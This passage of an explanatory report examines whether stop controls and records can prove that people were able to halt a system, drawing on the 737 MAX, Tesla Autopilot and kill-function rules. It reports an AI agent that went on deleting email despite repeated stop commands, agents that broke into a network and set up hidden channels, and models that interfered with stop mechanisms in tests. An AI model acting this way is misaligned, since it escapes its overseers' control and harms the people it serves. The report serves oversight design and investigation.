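C. B. Martin challenged that sort of definition in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) with an imaginary device called an electro-fink. In one version, the device cuts the current in a live wire the instant anything touches it. The wire is live while nobody touches it, but touching it would not give anyone a shock. A disposition is *finkish* if the conditions that should trigger it would remove it. David Lewis proposed a better definition in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, a glass is fragile if striking it would break it, provided it kept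 its present internal structure for long enough.

Lewis's proviso suits the word "fragile", but an investigator can't rely on it. A maintenance engineer may truthfully report that a stop is in working order, meaning that its circuits would halt the machine if they remained unchanged. The investigator needs to know whether the circuits would have remained unchanged in the emergency.

Suppose a warehouse's stop command travels over the same network as its robots' messages. In every test on a quiet network, the command arrives within a tenth of a second. When the robots malfunction, they flood the network and the command waits in a queue. Martin's wire goes dead because someone touches it, whereas this network fails because of the same malfunction that makes someone press the stop button. The difference hardly matters for testing, because a thousand tests on a quiet network would all succeed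 even though the stop would fail in an emergency.

### The cut-out switches of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both carried software called MCAS, which was meant to protect against stalling by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On flight 302, a faulty sensor on the left side measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air as 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the right never went above 15.3 degrees around that time.

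The pilots' stop command was a pair of switches between their seats that could disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the sequence below, in Universal Time. It records the stabiliser's position in units, with a lower number meaning that the stabiliser pushes the nose further down. The aircraft took off with the stabiliser at 5.6 units.

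| Time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First automatic nose-down movement, lasting nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots use electric trim, the motor controlled from their yokes, to bring the nose up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second automatic movement | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots use electric trim again | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
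| 05:40:41 | Third automatic command | No movement |
| 05:41:54 | First officer reports that manual trim is not working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric trim inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Fourth automatic movement, lasting about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| About 05:43:43 | Recording ends | About 1 |

The switches worked as Boeing had designed them to, and the third automatic command produced no movement. The crew had therefore stopped the software within 41 seconds of the first command, but all 157 people on board died three minutes later.

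The stop had not brought the aircraft to a safe state. The stabiliser was still far below the 4.6 units where it had been before the software acted, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that this left them only a wheel to turn by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit voice recording, in which both pilots strained to move the wheel and remarked that it was not working.

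Air pressing on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn, and if the tail surfaces stay in the same position, the load grows with the square of the airspeed. The engines had stayed close to take-off power, and while the switches were off, the left airspeed reading rose from about 305 knots to about 340. By that rule, the load grew by nearly a quarter (our calculation, not the bureau's).

A mechanic who tested the trim wheel on the ground that morning would probably have found nothing wrong with it. In flight, the further the software pushed the nose down, the more the pilots needed the wheel and the harder it was to turn. This is close to what philosophers call a finkish ability, one that disappears when someone tries to use it. A test would have revealed the problem only if it was done at high speed with the stabiliser badly out of position.

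Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done about this. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* noted that the preliminary report left open whether speed had made the wheel too stiff or the pilots had not known how to use it. For the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), investigators assessed the forces on the wheel in a simulator and on a test rig. FlightGlobal reports that they called the manual forces "unbearable". American investigators agreed that the software's nose-down commands were part of the cause, but argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft.

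The recorded figures partly support the American view. In about eight seconds before the cut-out, electric trim moved the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units. At that rate, about ten more seconds would have brought it back to 4.6, and the pilots could then have thrown the switches with much less load on the tail. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had explained in a bulletin that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the load before the cut-out, and Ethiopian Airlines had put the bulletin in its manuals.

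There probably was a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft. It is harder to say whether the crew could be expected to find it. The bulletin told pilots that they could trim first, but didn't warn them that the wheel might be immovable if they didn't. A stall warning was also shaking the captain's control column throughout. According to AeroInside, the final report criticises Boeing for giving crews no procedures for MCAS in training or in the operating manual.

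The crew then seem to have reversed their own stop. FlightGlobal reports that the captain called "Put them up", apparently an order to restore the switches, and that the inquiry thought the crew were probably looking for another way to relieve the force. Restoring the switches gave them back the electric motor but also reconnected MCAS, which made its last nose-down movement nine seconds after the crew's final trim inputs began. A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have let them use the motor without reconnecting MCAS.

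On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the same aircraft followed the runaway stabiliser checklist and, according to the NTSB, used manual trim for the rest of the flight. This shows that the stop worked at that crew's speed and stabiliser position. An investigator would have to compare both with those of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 before using this success as evidence that the stop would have worked there too.

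### Freedom from bypass

A working stop is little use if the action can take effect by another route. Computer security has had a standard for preventing this since 1972, when James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force described a *reference monitor*, a part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to reach data and allows or refuses it. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The same requirements suit any control that lets a person refuse a payment, a launch or a deletion.

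To check that every action went through the gate, an investigator compares the system's effects with the gate's approvals. If a bank's statement shows 1,000 payments and the gate approved only 997 of them, three payments bypassed it. A perfect match shows that no payment bypassed the gate that day, but a bypass may have existed without being used. The investigator therefore also lists every person and program that held a password for the account. She can then set the gate to refuse everything in a test copy of the system, and any payment that still goes out reveals a bypass.

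To check for tampering, an investigator needs to find out who could have changed the gate's rules or software before the event, including the system the gate was supposed to restrain. The investigator can compare the software on the gate with the approved copy and check who held administrator rights that day. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant, built to reprogram the controllers that were meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

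The gate has to be small because the other two requirements cover every possible route and every possible change, and testing a sample of them can't rule out exceptions. A relay that cuts the power to a motor has so few states that an engineer can try them all. If the gate is a large language model that judges whether each command is safe, tests can measure how often it has been wrong but can't guarantee that it won't be wrong in the future.

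A software layer that checks every action may still fail to stop unsafe ones. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The layer can refuse an action, interrupt it or hand control to a person, and the researchers claim to prove that every action must pass through it. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe actions continued in 22.2 per cent of cases with the layer and in all cases without it. This is a large improvement, but an operator could not have relied on the layer to interrupt the robot every time.

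### AI agents that kept going

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw look through her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it began clearing out old messages. Screenshots reproduced by Willison (2026) show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

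The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. She had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, but the extent of the damage is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Many mail services keep deleted messages for some time, so a deletion isn't necessarily permanent.

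Perez distinguishes between the model, which only produces text, and the ordinary program that turns the text into actions. Yue's "stop" messages failed because they went to the model as more text to take into account. When she killed the processes, she stopped the program itself, so it didn't matter what the model would have written next. Perez lists other stops of this kind, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

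The instruction to wait for approval had failed earlier. Yue explained that it had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the agent condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room, and the agent lost the instruction. This fits the philosophers' pattern well, because she had more to lose in the large inbox and its size removed the safeguard. By Anderson's standard there was no gate, since the approval requirement existed only in the agent's working memory and the agent could delete messages without approval.

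Some AI models have interfered with stop mechanisms in tests, which is another reason to want a stop mechanism the agent can't access. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents on its own network. OpenAI could have halted the agents themselves, but it did not yet know what they had done.

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how often a stop is missing. It found no stop in about 80 per cent of 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code each incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. He developed these questions using 80 other incidents. He left out cases in which AI was incidental.

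Of the 972 incidents in which nothing stopped the system, 340 had an available stop that nobody used. In the other 632, no stop existed, though one was possible. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. Of the 241 stops that happened, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

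Even the 20 per cent probably overstates how often a stop prevented harm. Perez counts Uber's decision to suspend its tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, although the pedestrian was already dead. He does not count a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots within days of one running into a child, reasoning that the harm was complete. It is hard to see how the two cases differ, and neither decision could have prevented the injury that prompted it.

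The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' codes matched in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, though it tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the codes had matched, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed five. He had decided in advance to code deepfakes and similar content as lacking a legal remedy, which raises the legal share.

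His finding that autonomous systems mostly lack a technical means of stopping rests on 35 incidents, 30 of which he classed as technical gaps. Fifteen of those involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like Yue's. The study gives investigators a reason to check whether a stop existed at all, but its percentages don't show how likely a particular agent was to have obeyed a stop command.

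### How often a stop fails on demand

Engineers can estimate those odds for simple devices. A broken stop switch usually gives no sign of being broken, so the fault stays hidden until someone tests the switch or needs it. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and engineers test the switch every *T* hours and repair what they find, the chance that it is broken rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next. On average it is half of that:

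Average chance of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If a stop system develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it develops one about every 57 years. With yearly tests, which are 8,760 hours apart, the average probability that the stop fails when needed is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. The stop would fail in about one of every 114 emergencies.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure | Chance just before the next test |
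|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 685 |
| One year | 1 in 114 | 1 in 57 |
| Ten years | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 6 |

The last row uses the exact formula because the approximation overstates the risk over long periods. An investigator knows when the emergency happened, so she can often estimate the risk at that time instead of using the average. If the last test was eleven months earlier, the chance that a hidden fault had developed was about 1 in 62.

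The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. If each yearly test finds only nine tenths of the possible faults, and the rest stay hidden for the ten years that the switch is in service, the switch's average chance of failure over those years nearly doubles, to about 1 in 60. A second stop button helps less if it shares a cable or a power supply with the first. Yue's three orders to stop all went to the same model, so they were hardly three separate chances.

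The formula's largest omission is design faults. It covers only parts that wear out or break at random, and the trim wheel on flight 302 had not broken. A switch with a very low calculated failure rate can still fail every time a certain condition arises.

A stop also depends on every other step between the warning and the safe state. Suppose the operator notices the warning with probability 0.90 and acts in time with probability 0.80, the command arrives with probability 0.99, and the machine reaches a safe state with probability 0.95. If the four are independent, they all succeed with probability 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent. The stop would fail in nearly one emergency in three, even though each step succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. A perfect communication link would barely change the result, whereas raising the operator's 0.80 to 0.90 would increase the overall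 chance of success to 76 per cent.

The four figures are seldom independent, because a power cut may disable the alarm and the network together. However they are connected, they put the overall chance that a stop command would have worked between 64 and 80 per cent. Measuring them on quiet days would be a more serious problem, because all four may be lower in an emergency.

### Drills and kill functions

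An organisation can improve on these estimates by using the stop before it has to. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, applies to AI the distinction auditors make between a control's design, implementation and *operating effectiveness*. A wiring diagram is evidence of a stop's design, and a photograph of the installed button is evidence of its implementation. Operating effectiveness means that people used the stop repeatedly over the period in question and it worked.

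A drill that resembles the emergency is good evidence of whether a stop command would have worked. The system should be running the same software under a heavy load, with the usual night staff, and the drill should continue until someone has confirmed that the harmful action ceased. Where a full stop would be dangerous or very expensive, engineers can test the stop path in overlapping sections, although they may miss a fault that appears only when everything runs together.

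Drills alone can't establish high reliability. Ten successful drills in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating the 1 in 114 failure rate would take about 340 successes in a row, so engineers use failure data from many identical devices instead. An investigator can learn much more from one failed drill, especially if nobody repaired the fault before the event.

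Practice may also help people remember that the stop exists. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons on escalators. Perez notes that in July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time someone used the stop within about two minutes. One case isn't enough to establish that the campaign was the reason.

Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A companion regulation requires trading venues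 to be able to cancel a member's orders too, for example when the member's own systems can't.

The regulation's rule on cancelling orders covers more of a stop command's path than most rules about stopping do, but it applies only to unexecuted orders. At Knight Capital, cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone the trades already made, and the faulty software would have kept sending new orders until someone shut it down or cut its connection. The regulation separately requires that a firm be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorder in the market.

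A cancellation can also leave a firm worse off. Suppose a firm has bought shares in Paris and has an order waiting in Frankfurt to sell the same number. Cancelling every order would leave it holding shares that may lose value. An investigator who reads that a firm tested its kill function every year should therefore ask whether the test cancelled real orders on every venue, whether new orders kept arriving, and what the firm still owned afterwards.

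## Records that can prove control, and their limits

A trading firm that tests its kill function every year can usually produce a signed test report. The report is evidence that a test took place on a particular day, but it doesn't show who could have used the function at 10.14 on the morning of a loss, or whether its connection to the exchange was working then. Investigators need records created during the event, but many of the records that organisations offer after an accident describe how the system was supposed to work.

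### Matching each claim to a record

The claim that people could have stopped a system contains at least six smaller claims, and each needs its own record.

| Claim about the event | Record that could prove it | Weak record often offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person held authority at that minute | The duty roster, matched to logins and account permissions at that time | A policy document that names a role |
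| The operator's screen showed what she needed | A recording of the screen, or the stored data and software version needed to redraw it | A picture from the training manual |
| The warning came before the decision, and both came in time | Time-stamped entries from the warning system and the console | An approval tick with a date |
| The stop path was working | Fault and connection records for that hour, and the last full test | A design certificate |
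| No action took another route | Effects counted by an outsider and matched to approvals | The approval system's own log |
| A refusal would have lasted | The later history of cases that the operator refused | A count of refusals |

An approval tick proves little because several events can produce it. The operator may have studied the case for ten minutes or clicked without looking. If three people share a login, any of them may have clicked. Some software may also record "approved" when a time limit expires, so the tick doesn't even show that a person was present.

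The record of what the operator saw is probably the one organisations most often lack. Suppose a control room's screen lists the eight newest alarms, and forty arrive within a minute during an emergency. The one that matters is off the screen after a few seconds. The alarm log will contain it, with the correct time, which is evidence that the system raised the alarm. Only a recording or an accurate reconstruction of the screen would show how little time the operator had to read it.

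The last row is useful when the operator did not refuse. If a benefits officer refused 100 claims last year and the software paid 30 of them within a week anyway, an investigator has reason to doubt that a refusal on the day in question would have lasted. To find such payments, she has to check what eventually happened to each refused claim, because a monthly total of refusals doesn't show this.

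### Sixteen crashes and the last second

An accurate record can still mislead if it captures the wrong moment. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. The cars were using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed sixteen such crashes, including some into road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

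The log of such a crash can correctly show that a human was driving at impact. But a car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres in one second, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond won't have braked by then, so Autopilot handed back control too late for the driver to use it. The one-second figure is an average, so Autopilot may have disengaged earlier in some of the sixteen crashes. NHTSA gave no reason for the late disengagements, and its summary doesn't suggest that Tesla intended them to shift the blame.

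The drivers may still have had time to act, even though the handover came late. In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. More detailed data existed for eleven of the crashes, and no driver in those crashes took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. The drivers could have braked at any time, so an investigator should look at those eight seconds and largely ignore whether the driver or the system was in control during the last second.

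Reporting rules include crashes in which the system switched off shortly before impact by covering a set period beforehand. The Drive explains that US regulators collect reports of crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within the previous 30 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 870 metres in that time. Tesla also counts a crash in its own safety statistics if Autopilot switched off within five seconds before impact.

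The eleven cars also recorded that every driver's hands were on the wheel. This was Tesla's test of whether a driver was supervising, and all eleven drivers met it. Four of the cars gave no reminder to pay attention during their last stretch on Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, found the same pattern in a larger set of crashes. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 frontal crashes, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

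These figures exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so the 82 per cent doesn't measure how often supervision fails. It does show that a driver could pass Tesla's test without responding to the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

A record of the driver's own action can mislead too. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to or without noticing, usually by moving the wheel, while the car went on controlling its speed. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The log of such a crash would include a driver override, which an investigator could easily mistake for a decision to take over.

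### How a tamper-evident log works

Even when the right records exist, the organisation that holds them may wish they were different. A *tamper-evident log* lets an outsider detect later changes. It relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the record produces a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

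h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record in entry *i*, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler one that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The records are times in minutes and seconds after two o'clock, so 2 minutes 19 seconds becomes 219. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

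| Entry | Event | True time | Fingerprint | Altered time | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software detects a fault | 2:05 | 205 | 2:05 | 205 |
| 2 | Warning appears on the operator's screen | 2:19 | 654 | 2:09 | 644 |
| 3 | A valve opens and releases toxic gas | 2:22 | 800 | 2:22 | 730 |

The second fingerprint comes from 7 × 205 + 219 = 1,654, and the third from 7 × 654 + 222 = 4,800. The operator had three seconds of warning. After the accident, a manager changes entry 2 so that the operator appears to have had thirteen.

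If the manager changes only the time in entry 2, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get 644 where the log has 654. If he also replaces that fingerprint, entry 3 will no longer match it. If he recalculates every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards, an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. However, an outsider who noted the newest fingerprint before the change will have 800, while the manager's chain now ends in 730.

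Someone outside the organisation therefore has to hold the newest fingerprint. It could be a regulator, an insurer or a commercial time-stamping service. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for armed forces depends on the same principle, with an international body receiving a short code for each attack record.

The outsider also has to receive fingerprints often. If the organisation sends one every hour, the manager has from two minutes past two until three o'clock to rewrite the log before anyone else holds a fingerprint that covers the accident. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so sending one every minute uses very little data. The toy formula is too simple for real use, because a forger could adjust several records until the chain ended in 800 again. Nobody has found a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

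A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it, and it doesn't stop anyone from destroying the log. If the owner deletes the whole log, the number held by the outsider proves that a log existed but doesn't show what it contained. The self-published LUMINA-30 criteria for effective refusal include whether logs are "complete, durable, and reviewable". A hash chain helps a reviewer trust what she reads, but an organisation has to ensure that logs are complete and durable in other ways.

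### Clocks that agree

One clock timed all three entries in that example. In a larger system, a server may record the warning, a console may record the operator's click, and a machine in another city may record the harm, each using its own clock.

When the times of a warning and of the last chance to react come from different logs, the possible difference between their clocks must be smaller than the intervention window the investigator wants to measure. Suppose the server's log puts the warning at 10:00:00, and the machine's log implies that the operator had to begin reacting by 10:00:04. The apparent window is four seconds. If the clocks may have differed by up to three seconds, the true window was between one and seven seconds, so the operator had at least some time. If they may have differed by up to five, the true window was between minus one and nine seconds, and the records can't establish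 that the operator had any time at all. A hospital with six hours to correct a prescription can tolerate clocks that differ by minutes, but in the Tempe crash the window was as short as one second.

Financial regulators have required more accurate clocks for faster trading. A 2017 EU regulation allowed the clocks of firms engaged in high-frequency trading to differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds, but allowed a difference of one second for trades that people arranged by voice.

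An investigator can sometimes correct for a difference between two devices' clocks if both devices recorded the same event. If a console logged sending a command at 10:00:07 and the machine logged receiving it at 10:00:04, the machine's clock was at least three seconds behind the console's. Records kept for other purposes can also help establish the timeline, as the operator's phone records and the video from inside the car did in the Tempe investigation.

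### What a perfect log leaves out

A log can have accurate timestamps and unbroken fingerprints and still omit the action that caused the harm. For example, a hospital's software might record every dose that a nurse approves, while a maintenance account can release drugs from the cabinet without writing to the log. Examining the log would not reveal such a release, because the entries before and after it would still be consistent, but counting the drugs left in the cabinet might.

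Investigators therefore need a record made by someone who had no part in the approval. A bank can list the payments that left an account, a cloud company can list the machines a customer's software started, and the recipient of an email has a timestamped copy. A second copy of the same log does not help, because it leaves out the same things.

Comparing such a record with the approvals can reveal approvals without a matching payment, as well as bypasses. The command may have failed, someone may have cancelled it, or someone may have invented the entry. If an operator claims to have refused a transfer, the bank's list can also confirm that the money did not move.

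Outside records may be the only ones that reveal the harm, as Hugging Face's did when OpenAI's agents broke in. Perez cites a later investigation that found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. A log of only the approved channels would have contained none of these messages.

Tesla's crash data had more ordinary gaps. NHTSA found that the company did not know about every crash involving Autopilot, even among severe ones, and identified some that Tesla's data link had never reported. A car could report a crash only if it had a mobile signal and its antenna still worked. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police nationally in 2021 set off an airbag. Most competitors knew less,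 since they relied mainly on customers to tell them. Even so, a crash rate calculated from Tesla's records alone would have left out many minor crashes and some severe ones.

### The missing snapshot

A dispute over one crash shows what can happen when the company under investigation holds the decisive record. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle at the end of the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

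After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles a package of data called a snapshot, which Tesla can use to reconstruct what the car detected and planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla immediately and received an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

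Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and, from May 2023, asked for the crash data. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives each side's explanation. Tesla said it had searched its index by the car computer's ID number and by the trip number, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car never sent the snapshot. The plaintiffs said that the snapshot had arrived and been properly indexed, that someone at Tesla had later tried to delete it, and that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it.

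In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. At a joint inspection that October, Tesla extracted more log data but no snapshot. A hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then accepted that it had had the data from the beginning. It called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and its lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

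Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called its failure to find the data in time negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. However, Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

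An outsider could not have told a faulty search from a cover-up during those seventeen months. Tesla kept the data, searched for it and reported the result, and the plaintiffs could not check that result until they had the hardware. The confirmation in the car's memory then served as an independent record. If the car had also sent the snapshot's fingerprint to a third party on the night of the crash, the plaintiffs could have shown much earlier that a snapshot existed, although they would still have needed the data itself.

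The car's copy could easily have been lost. About two months after the crash, the police investigator took both control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding contradictory evidence, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit. An expert for the plaintiffs said that switching on such a unit can start software updates, which may overwrite the data investigators are looking for. It is safer to copy the memory before anyone restarts the device.

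Both sides thought the recovered data helped them. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending. The plaintiffs also claimed that separate log data would prove the radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away.

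Whether the car could have given a usable warning could depend on whether the distance was 170 or 350 feet. If a driver was traveling at 60 miles an hour, took 1.5 seconds to respond and braked hard at 9 m/s², he would have needed about 263 feet to stop. A warning at 350 feet would therefore have left enough room to stop short of the vehicle, but a warning at 170 feet would not. Neither distance is enough to determine whether McGee could have prevented the crash, because a driver looking ahead would not have had to wait for the car's warning.

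In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the court to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Among other things, it argued that the data dispute was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, that the judge had found no cover-up, and that the accusations had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom rejected the request in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

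### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use, but the Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Hiring software could therefore comply with Article 12 without logging who approved a rejection.

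Article 19 requires the supplier to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. The logs must be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Benavides family sued two years after the crash and asked for the data two years after that, so a six-month minimum would have been of little use to them. The duties cover only logs under the supplier's or the user's control, so a record held by another company may fall outside both. None of the three articles requires an outside party to hold fingerprints of the logs or limits how far clocks may be off. The articles take effect with the Act's other high-risk duties, from December 2027 at the earliest.

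Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. In 2025 the standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a draft standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has been developing a common format for recording how AI agents call models and tools, which would make it easier to compare logs from different suppliers. By default, though, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of instructions and replies, which can be long and private. Such a log might record that an agent called its email tool at 6.02 p.m. but omit the message in which its owner had just told it to stop.

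Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved when someone interrupts a system. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. Such a right would have helped the police in Key Largo, who had to take the car's computer to its manufacturer to find out what was on it.

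UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant supervision. Each car with such a system must have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It logs when and how the driving system was switched on or off, when and why it issued a request for the driver to take over, and when it reduced or suppressed the driver's own inputs. It also logs emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect it from manipulation.

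An investigator can use these entries to work out how long before a collision the car asked for help and whether it accepted the driver's steering, but not what the driver was looking at. Each time stamp may be wrong by up to one second. This matters little when the car asks the driver to take over, since it normally has to allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. But in a case like Tempe, the clock error might be as long as the whole window if an investigator compared the recorder with a roadside camera. The regulation does not cover systems such as Autopilot, which the driver has to supervise throughout.

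### What the records cost

Storage is the easiest requirement to estimate. If a recording of an operator's screen takes up two megabits a second, one console produces 21.6 gigabytes a day, and fifty consoles produce about 200 terabytes in six months. If each console instead logs 10,000 events a day at 200 bytes each, all fifty produce about 18 gigabytes over the same period. An organisation can save most of the space that screen recordings take up by storing the data behind the display and the software needed to redraw it instead of video.

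An automated system can overwrite its recordings continuously and keep only the minutes around a trigger, much as a Tesla compiles a snapshot after a crash. This method suits collisions because a sensor can detect them. An insurer's computer has no sensor for a wrongful refusal of treatment, so the recording may be gone by the time the patient complains.

Detailed records of operators are also a form of surveillance, and they can weaken the control they are supposed to document. An employer can use the log that proves a doctor read a file for six minutes to see that she is slower than her colleagues. Cigna's former medical director alleged that the company used such timings in deciding raises, and an operator who expects that has a reason to hurry. An operator who knows that her manager counts her refusals may refuse less often. An organisation can reduce this risk by sealing detailed records,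 opening them only after an incident or for an agreed audit, and logging who opened them.

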